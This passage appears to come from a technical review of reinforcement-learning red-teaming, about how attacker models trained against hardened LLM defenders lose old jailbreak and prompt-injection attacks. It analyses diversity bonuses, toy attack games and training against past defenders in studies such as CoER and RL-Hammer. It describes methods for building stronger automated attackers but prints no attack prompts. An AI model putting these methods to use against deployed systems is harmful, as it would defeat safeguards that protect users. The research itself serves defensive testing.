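
Here b measures overlap in wording with the stored attacks, using sequences of three to five words, and c measures similarity in meaning. If both run from 0 to 1, an exact repeat of the stored attacks costs 5 points, and an attack with both scores at 0.5 costs about 2.1. (As printed, the two similarity scores have minus signs, which would make the penalty reward repetition. The published diversity scores only make sense without those signs, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

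This kind of penalty is good for finding new attacks, but it could speed up the loss of old ones. Suppose the attacker in the X/Y game has trained against the default and stored 950 successful Xs and 50 successful Ys. Once it faces the hardened model, X is the worse attack and also gets the larger penalty for being familiar. X becomes the more novel choice only when the stored Ys outnumber the stored Xs. By then, X may be so unlikely that the attacker never produces it.

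If the store kept only recent attacks, X would count as novel again much sooner. Designers who care about the default model should therefore consider what the store contains and when old entries leave it. Tan and colleagues describe their pool as the attacks that have succeeded so far and mention no age limit.

### Entropy bonuses that changed only the wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attackers converge on a narrow set of framings and tried two ways to stop this. Both act on tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time, rather than on whole strategies.

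The first was an entropy bonus on the opening five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\beta(\bar r)\,\bar H \quad \text{if } \bar H < 2.0$$

$\bar H$ is the average entropy over those tokens, so the bonus switches off once the openings are unpredictable enough. The weight β grows when the attacker's average reward $\bar r$ falls below 0.8, so that an attacker with low reward explores more. The weight was hard to set. A maximum of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but at 0.15 the bonus dominated training and the attacks became incoherent.

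The other method, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects cancel out. It doesn't use a bonus. Its corrections were small, at most about 12%, because the two effects were already close to balanced.

The comparison used three attackers whose training differed only in the entropy method. All three trained against an unmodified GPT-4.1, and each wrote eight attacks per test request.

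| | No entropy method | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus reduced the overlap in wording by more than a quarter, but the average distance in meaning rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the attackers trained with no entropy method or with OPEFO nearly always wrapped the request in the same kind of fiction. The attacker with the bonus added some professional settings, such as a training course, but still presented each request as part of a harmless project. The bonus also lowered its success rate against the model it was training on by about 10 points.

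This comparison measures success against an unmodified model with and without a variety bonus. It shows how much the bonus lowers success, but not whether an attacker with the bonus would have kept more of its old attacks during co-training, because none of the three attackers had been used against a hardened version of the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes attackers to narrow their range of strategies, and that the remedy has to act on strategy or meaning. Random choices among tokens don't help much, because the same strategy can be worded in many ways. They suggest an extra reward for strategies that differ from those in the same group or in earlier attempts.

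An extra reward would need careful scaling in their system, which normalises each reward separately within each group before combining them. As with MAGIC's reward, this removes differences in scale. Novelty scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 would have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so a trivial rewording could receive as much reward as a new strategy unless the novelty score ignored small differences.

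They also suggest giving the attacker several system prompts, each asking for a different strategy. This could protect an old attack more directly than a bonus does. If a fifth of the prompts asked for X, the attacker would keep using it, and the group-relative update would compare each X only with other Xs, so X would no longer be penalised for its low success rate against the hardened model. Just over half of the groups of 16 would still contain a success, which would give training some signal. This would work only if the attacker followed the instruction, and Bullwinkel and colleagues have not tried it.

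TriPlay-RL includes something similar, since each starting prompt gives the attacker an example of one of nine techniques. But when Tan and colleagues removed both the similarity penalty and the changing defender, the attacker collapsed into repeating fixed templates. The attacker's reward has no term for using the technique in the example, which may be why the examples made so little difference.

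### A similarity penalty with and without co-training

Tan and colleagues ran the attacker against a changing defender and a fixed one, each with and without the penalty. The diversity score below is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more varied attacks. The two test models are Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which is easy to attack, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is hard.

| Defender | Similarity penalty | Diversity | ASR, easy model | ASR, hard model |
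|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Changing | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Fixed | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Fixed | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The changing defender accounts for most of the increase in variety. It raises the diversity score by 0.43 with the penalty and by 0.51 without it, while the penalty adds 0.07 with a changing defender and 0.15 with a fixed one. This fits with Self-RedTeam and the first half of Tava's runs. These figures come from the fourth iteration of training, so they don't rule out a later decline like the one Tava saw.

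During co-training, the penalty cost the attacker 5.5 points on the easy model. If each rate comes from about 1,000 attacks, that is nearly four standard errors. The gain on the hard model, 0.6 points, is well within the noise. With a fixed defender, the penalty looks like a better deal, raising success on the hard model from 0.2% to 2.8% for a loss of 3.1 points on the easy one. (The running text gives 2.8% for the attacker without the penalty too, which would cancel the gain, but this looks like a misreading of the table.)

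The attacker with neither safeguard wrote almost the same attack every time. That attack worked on 98.2% of attempts against the easy model, which had taken no part in training, but almost never worked against the hard model, which had been one of the attacker's opponents. Testing only on the easy model would have made narrowing look harmless, or even useful.

These are still not tests of forgetting. The defender in TriPlay-RL starts as a Qwen3 model, so neither test model is the defender's default configuration. The hard model also stayed in training as a fixed extra opponent with a fifth of the reward weight, so the attacker had a reason to keep any attack that worked on it, with or without a penalty.

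Tan and colleagues also trained attackers of three sizes, each starting from the same model as its defender. They tested them throughout training on Qwen3-8B, the starting model for the middle-sized attacker and its defender, and report that success generally rose over the iterations. The largest attacker's success rate rose from 22% to 68%, although its own defender started as the larger Qwen3-14B. These attackers improved against models like the default while being penalised for repetition. But their reward also depended on the fixed extra opponents, and the improvement can't be credited to variety without a matching run that drops only the penalty.

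### Variety that protects nothing

An attacker can satisfy a variety reward with differences that have nothing to do with how an attack works. In Tava's follow-up, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request fell by nearly half in two of the runs, but a measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed. Toward the end of the co-trained run, more than 80% of attacks had the same four-word opening, yet that measure still rated them as almost entirely different. A reward based on exact wording would therefore have picked up very little of the narrowing.

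Measures of meaning have weaknesses too. In Tava's untrained attackers, the shortest third of attack pairs were about a quarter further apart than the longest third, so an attacker rewarded for distance could increase its reward by writing shorter prompts. A reward for an even mix of attack types would also have been misleading in one of Tava's runs. The mix became more even, which would have raised the reward, but attacks of the same type on the same request grew much more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

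The bonus can also reward attacks that are truly different but useless. Suppose the X/Y game also has a type Z that never works on either model. With an in-batch bonus of λ = 1, the shares against the hardened model settle at about 17% for X, 72% for Y and 12% for Z. The attacker writes Z almost as often as X because, against the hardened model, both get nearly all their reward from being different. Success against the default model falls from 26% to 21%, and each additional useless type would lower it further.

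The obvious fix is to pay the bonus only when an attack succeeds:

$$r_i = s_i\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{dist}(a_i,a_j)\right)$$

Z now gets no reward and disappears, but X also loses most of its protection because it succeeds only 5% of the time against the hardened model. Even when X is rare enough to get the largest possible bonus, its average reward is 0.05(1 + λ), compared with 0.60 for Y. X therefore survives only if λ is more than 11, and at that weight the attacker would be training almost entirely for variety.

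X and Z are hard to tell apart when the training program runs them only against the hardened model. To distinguish them, it has to run them against a model on which X still succeeds.

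## Would training against several defences at once prevent the loss?

Training against several defences at once should prevent most of the loss if the attacker can tell which defence it faces, and can prevent some of it otherwise. When the default configuration stays in training alongside the hardened one, old attacks keep earning reward, so training directly favours keeping them. How well this works depends on the default's share of training. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), attackers did better against the original model when they also trained against past defenders, although attackers trained without past defenders don't seem to have got worse against it.

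### The X/Y game with two opponents

In the X/Y game, X succeeds 80% of the time against the default model and 5% against the hardened model, while Y succeeds 10% and 60% of the time. Suppose each rewrite is equally likely to face either model, and the attacker can't tell which. X then succeeds 42.5% of the time on average and Y 35%, so training leads the attacker to use only X. The attacker keeps its 80% success rate against the default model but succeeds only 5% of the time against the hardened one.

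Rewarding the attacker for the lower of its two success rates gives a mixture instead. If X makes up a share p of the rewrites, the two rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{default}} = 0.10 + 0.70p, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{hardened}} = 0.60 - 0.55p$$

and they are equal at p = 0.4, where both are 38%. The training program has to calculate this reward over many rewrites. If it paid only for single rewrites that beat both models, an X would earn the reward 4% of the time and a Y 6% (assuming the two outcomes are independent), and the attacker would end up with Y alone.

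An attacker that knows which model it faces doesn't have to compromise. It uses X on the default and Y on the hardened model.

| Training | Attacks used | ASR, default | ASR, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model only | Y | 10% | 60% |
| Average of both | X | 80% | 5% |
| Worse of the two | 40% X, 60% Y | 38% | 38% |
| Attacker knows the defence | X on the default, Y on the hardened model | 80% | 60% |

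### How much of the training the default needs

Let w be the share of training that uses the default. For an attacker that can't tell the models apart, X and Y are equally good when

$$0.80w + 0.05(1-w) = 0.10w + 0.60(1-w)$$

which gives w = 0.44. Below 44%, the attacker moves to Y just as it would if the default had never been there. A token share of 10% or 20% therefore achieves nothing in this game. TriPlay-RL kept a fixed extra opponent with a fifth of the reward weight, which would be too little here.

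GRPO makes the switch less abrupt if each group of rewrites is tested against only one model. It divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewrites fail or nearly all succeed. As the attacker abandons X, its rewrites start failing against the default model, and the rare Xs that succeed get large advantages. In large groups, X disappears only if w is below about 32%, and Y only if w is above about 59%. With equal shares, the attacker settles at about 78% X, which gives an ASR of 65% against the default model and 17% against the hardened one.

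*Peer Pressure* deliberately avoids this effect by standardising advantages across the whole batch, because dividing within each group reweights training by difficulty. The objection is sensible in general, but here the reweighting protects the attack that is disappearing.

### Remedies from game-playing programs

Researchers who train programs to play games have long had to decide which old opponents to keep. Rosin and Belew (1997) added a hall of fame to competitive coevolution, which saves the best player from each generation so that later players face a sample of them. In fictitious play, which dates back to the 1950s, each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far.

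Training a rewriter equally against every defender so far, a rough version of fictitious play, doesn't keep enough of the training on the default for long. The default makes up half of the opponents after one round of hardening, a third after two and a tenth after nine. If all the hardened versions resist X equally well, the default's share falls below the 44% threshold in the second round. Early hardened versions that are still vulnerable to X would delay this, but giving the default a fixed share is safer.

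Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can calculate the shares. PSRO fills in a table of results between all the saved players, much like a cross-play matrix, and uses it to choose the mixture of opponents for the next player. One common choice is the mixture that is hardest to beat. In the X/Y game, that mixture is 44% default and 56% hardened, and both attacks succeed against it 38% of the time. A new attacker would gain no advantage by favouring either attack, so PSRO would keep a saved X attacker and a saved Y attacker and use them in a ratio of 40 to 60.

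AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program (Vinyals et al., 2019), trained in a league of current and past players and could play more matches against the opponents that were harder to beat. Suppose a rewriter trains against each model in proportion to how often it fails against it. If it uses only Y, it fails 90% of the time against the default and 40% against the hardened model, so 69% of its training is against the default and it starts to use X again. If it uses only X, the default's share drops to 17%. The rewriter settles at about 52% X, for an ASR of 46% against the default and 32% against the hardened model. With this rule, nobody has to guess the right share in advance, but someone has to keep the default among the possible opponents.

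Recent projects don't always do so. In *Peer Pressure*, each attacker faces a frozen committee of four current defenders and earns a reward based on their average performance. A tournament replaces the weakest member of each population every 50 rounds. Using four defenders makes it harder for an attacker to exploit one defender's quirks. But all four harden together and the tournament favours strong ones, so the committee becomes steadily less like the original guard. *Peer Pressure* uses historical opponents to measure progress but doesn't train the attackers against them.

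### Attackers that can tell their targets apart

Wallace and colleagues give a different reason for using many defenders. In their preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, a single strategy no longer works everywhere, and the attacker learns to probe for each defender's weaknesses. They give no success rates for the single-defender runs, so we can't tell how large the benefit was or whether it applied to attacks on the original model.

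In the test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender sometimes failed on the others, which shows that they were tailored to particular defenders. In a rewriter that receives no feedback, this would suggest overfitting. GPT-Red, however, can send drafts to its target before submitting an attack, so the same result may be a sign that it adapts well to each target. In the X/Y game, an informed attacker sends Ys to the hardened model. Those Ys would succeed only 10% of the time when replayed on the default, but the attacker would succeed 80% of the time if it could target the default directly. The tester therefore has to let such an attacker attack the default afresh to find out whether it has lost any ability.

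Query access helps with a single target too. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that revised its attack after each answer with one that spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. The attacker that revised its attack succeeded more often, especially with many queries. It was a frozen model with a prompt, so its advantage didn't depend on special training.

An ordinary rewriter has no such access, but a red team usually knows which model it is attacking. The simplest solution may be to name the defence in the attacker's instructions. GRPO would then compare Xs and Ys under the same name, and the attacker could learn a different preference for each defence. Even if it picks the attack that suits its target only 90% of the time, its ASR is 73% against the default and 54.5% against the hardened model, far better than the 38% from the worst-case reward.

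### Past defenders in CoER

CoER hardens AI agents against prompt injections hidden in the data the agents read through their tools. The attacker and the defender both start as Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text several times during one task, and before each attempt it can read the agent's public actions so far. Zhang and colleagues don't tell the attacker which checkpoint it is facing, but it may be able to work this out from the agent's behaviour.

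The attacker first trains on 3,995 conversations in which two other models successfully attacked the original agent. It therefore starts co-training with attacks that suit the default. From then on it earns 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed one in the right format. The training program draws its pairings in fixed proportions:

- 40% current attacker against current defender, from which both learn
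- 25% current attacker against a past defender, from which only the attacker learns
- 25% past attacker against the current defender, from which only the defender learns
- 10% fixed attack templates against the current defender, from which only the defender learns

The attacker thus learns from 65% of the pairings, and in 38% of those (25 out of 65) it faces a past defender.

Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of the training, once each, to see what the history contributes. They then tested the attackers on the frozen original model and on the frozen defender from the version in which both roles had the history. The success rates below count only the runs in which the attack reached the agent.

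| Who meets past opponents | Pairings that train the attacker | Of these, against past defenders | ASR, original model | ASR, co-trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | None | 57.40% | 27.40% |
| Defender only | 40% | None | 58.20% | 27.70% |
| Attacker only | 90% | 56% | 63.10% | 29.15% |
| Both | 65% | 38% | 65.65% | 29.78% |

Both attackers that faced past defenders did better against the original model than both attackers that didn't. Comparing 63.10% with 58.20% is not quite fair, because the attacker that scored 63.10% learned from more than twice as many pairings. A better control for it is the attacker with no history on either side, which trained on an equal share of the pairings and scored 5.7 points lower. If nearly all of the 1,187 test cases count, the standard error of that gap is about 2 points, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain it. Extra attacker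 training can't explain the whole pattern either, since the best attacker learned from fewer pairings than the second best.

The comparison has other confounds. When only the attacker had history, its defender learned from just half of the pairings. A defender that learns more slowly stays close to the original model for longer, and training against it would help the attacker keep its skill against the original. This defender ended up slightly more resistant than the one trained with no history, which makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. In the last column, the attacker with history for both roles has an advantage because it trained against that defender. Each version had only one run, so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

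I would put most weight on a different number. Before co-training, the attacker's ASR against the original model was 49.55%.

With no history, it still rose to 57.40%. The past defenders apparently had no loss to prevent, unless the attacker reached a higher peak partway through. They increased the gain from 8 points to 14 when only the attacker had history, and to 16 when both roles did. In the transfer test's terms, they reduced missed improvement rather than forgetting.

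Zhang and colleagues also tested six attackers against six defenders. Success against the original model rises from 38.80% for the untrained attacker to 49.55% after its initial fine-tuning and 65.65% after co-training, whereas forgetting would make it fall. The ranking of the six attackers changes from one defender to another, which may reflect some specialisation. However, all six succeeded only 0.18% to 0.47% of the time against the final CoER defender, or in about two to six cases each, so their order there means little.

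In the training logs, the current attacker succeeded more often against past defenders than against the current one, by 5.5 points in the first third of the run and 4.3 points in the last third. An attacker that had badly overfit to the latest defender would have done worse against the past ones.

One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. In a separate test with at most three injections per task, the attacker from step 290 succeeded against the original model in only 40.0% of the runs that reached an injection point. Removing the limit in a similar test raised success by only about 3 points. If these figures were comparable with the 49.55% from before co-training, the attacker would have become less effective after all. It seems more likely that the runs were counted differently. Only about 64% of runs in the training logs reached an injection point. Without the limit, this attacker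 succeeded in 42.1% of all runs, and dividing that by 0.64 gives 65.8%, which is very close to the cross-play result. This remains a guess because Zhang and colleagues don't publish the counts behind the cross-play matrix.

CoER's pool of past defenders isn't designed to preserve success against the default either. It has four places, and checkpoints compete for them on their average reward:

$$w_i = S_i - \min_j S_j + 0.01$$

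Here $S_i$ is a checkpoint's average reward over the seven types of task, and $w_i$ is its weight when the program fills the places. The weakest candidate gets a weight of 0.01, and once there are twice as many candidates as places, the bottom half drops out. An early defender's score may be inflated because it faced weaker attackers, but the rule generally favours hardened checkpoints. Anyone who cares about the default could reserve one of the four places for it.

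### An easier second target

Some projects include an undefended target in training because it makes learning easier. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains a model to write prompt injections. According to *PISmith* (2026), RL-Hammer trains the attacker on an undefended target and a defended one together, so that it still gets some reward when it can't yet beat the defended target.

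GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attack fails, and such groups are rare with an undefended target. But the successes there reinforce attacks that work on the undefended target. This is useful if the same attacks also make progress against the defended target, which they don't in the X/Y game. *PISmith* reports that RL-Hammer still did poorly on hard benchmarks and that training with the second target required more compute.

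Training against an easy target alongside the main one keeps the attacker from forgetting how to attack the easy target. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses the RL-Hammer recipe to test defences against prompt injection, and pairs each main target with an easier one. For attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the easy target is the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward includes success against the smaller model, but includes success against an undefended Llama-3.3-70B only when that model is the main target. To prevent adversary overfitting, the easy target should be the main target in its default configuration.

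*Heads of Security* also generates each attacker's prompts once and replays them on every target, which produces a cross-play table that can reveal specialisation. Training a second attacker without the easy target would show how much that target contributes.

### Memory for the defender

Several methods that sound like joint training keep only the defender from forgetting. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) introduces ARLAS, which trains an attacker and a web agent together. The agent faces past attackers as well as the current one, so it has to keep resisting old attacks, but the attacker faces only the latest agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement in the defender-only version of their experiment. The attacker scored 58.20% against the original model, compared with 57.40% with no history, a difference well within the noise.

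A defender that forgets less could even make the attacker's loss more permanent. The X/Y game cycles back to X only if the defender forgets how to resist it, because otherwise X never becomes useful again during training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a store of past failures instead of past opponents. Their method, Safety Self-Play, has one model play both roles. Whenever the attacker gets a low reward, the program stores the harmful request it was working on, and whenever the defender does, the program stores the prompt that beat it. It later picks items to repeat by the score

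$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item i, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has repeated it, N is the number of items in the store and c sets how strongly the program favours neglected items. Hard items and rarely repeated ones therefore come up most often.

The defender practises on old attacks, but the attacker is given only old requests and has to write new prompts for them against the current model. It gets no reward for writing an attack that used to work. The program also deletes each successful prompt from its store once the defender can resist it, so the store doesn't preserve the attacks that a red team would want to keep for testing the default.

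Wang and colleagues report large gains for the defender. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. But this result doesn't measure how well the attacker would do against the original Qwen2.5-7B.

### Keeping old attacks and old attackers

A red team can also let the attacker specialise and keep copies of whatever the attacker might lose. The simplest archive is a list of prompts that have worked. Keeping the list takes almost no resources, but each prompt covers only the request it was written for.

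*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stores attacks in a library of small programs that can transform any request. One AI agent reads research papers and adds new attacks to the library, and another chooses which ones to use, guided by a record of each attack's success rate and cost. On HarmBench, the system succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B and 69% against GPT-4o, compared with 67% and 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo. It needed 82 queries to prepare, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000.

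A change in weights can't erase an attack from an archive like this, but the agent can stop choosing it. The targets in those tests were fixed. If the record pooled results from the default and hardened models, X's success rate would fall as it failed against the hardened one, and the agent would turn to other attacks. Recording a separate success rate for each defence would prevent this. Zhou and colleagues send a new attack back for improvement if it succeeds less than 30% of the time in a trial. In the X/Y game, X would pass that test only on the default model and Y only on the hardened one, so each attack would need a trial on both before being admitted to the archive.

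Saved attacker checkpoints are more flexible than saved prompts because they can handle new requests. In the first invented cross-play matrix, A0 succeeds 80% of the time against the default and 10% against D2, while A2 succeeds 25% and 55% of the time. If outcomes are independent, making one attempt with each checkpoint would succeed on 85% of requests against the default and about 60% against D2, compared with 44% and 80% for two attempts with A2. Using both checkpoints therefore lowers success against D2 but raises it by much more against the default. A red team that knows its target can avoid this loss by choosing the right checkpoint.

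Zhang and colleagues tested such a pool on their final, hardened defender, with four saved attackers making two attempts each. The first attempt succeeded in 3 of 1,187 cases, and at least one of the eight succeeded in 59 (5.0%). Eight attempts at the first attempt's success rate would reach 2.0% at most, so the other attackers probably found weaknesses that the first one missed. This comparison is rough because it relies on only three initial successes. The pool's success against the default model would need a separate test.

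A red team with room for only one attacker can set a minimum ASR against the default, then choose the checkpoint that meets it and has the highest ASR against the current defender. With a minimum of 50%, this rule picks A1 from the matrix, which scores 55% against the default and 20% against D2. This is more useful than choosing by ASR against the default alone, which would pick A0 and discard everything the attacker learned later. Neither rule can find an attacker that is good against both defenders unless training produced one.

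### What joint training costs

Testing every attack on a second defender doubles the number of answers the program has to generate and judge. For Tava's attacker, this would add 1,536 answers per iteration. CoER ran its models on 40 GPUs during training and used 16 of those GPUs for past attackers and defenders.

The alternative is to divide the same number of attacks between the defenders, which leaves fewer for the current one. This could slow the attacker's progress against the defence that the red team most wants to test. The CoER results show no sign of this. The attacker with history for both roles faced the current defender in only 40% of all pairings, compared with 90% for the attacker with no history, but still did 2.4 points better against the co-trained defender. Having trained alongside that defender could account for its lead, but the attacker with history only for its own role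 had not done so and was also ahead, by 1.75 points.

The two defenders can also pull the attacker's weights in opposite directions. In the X/Y game, X leads Y by 70 points against the default. If the two models have equal shares, X's average lead falls to 7.5 points, so by the replicator equation the attacker would take about nine times as long to return to X. If the default's share were close to the 44% threshold, the attacker would hardly move.

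Mixing both defenders in one GRPO group also adds noise. Suppose every rewrite in a large group is an X, and half face each model. Successes get an advantage of +1.16 and failures get −0.86, but whether a rewrite succeeds depends mostly on which model it faced. *Peer Pressure* avoids this by comparing each attempt only with others that faced the same opponents and the same task. This raised its code reviewers' balanced accuracy by 2.3 points over a baseline that used other conditions. Grouping by defender also removes the noise from a rewriter's training, but the conflict between X and Y remains unless the attacker can tell the two models apart.
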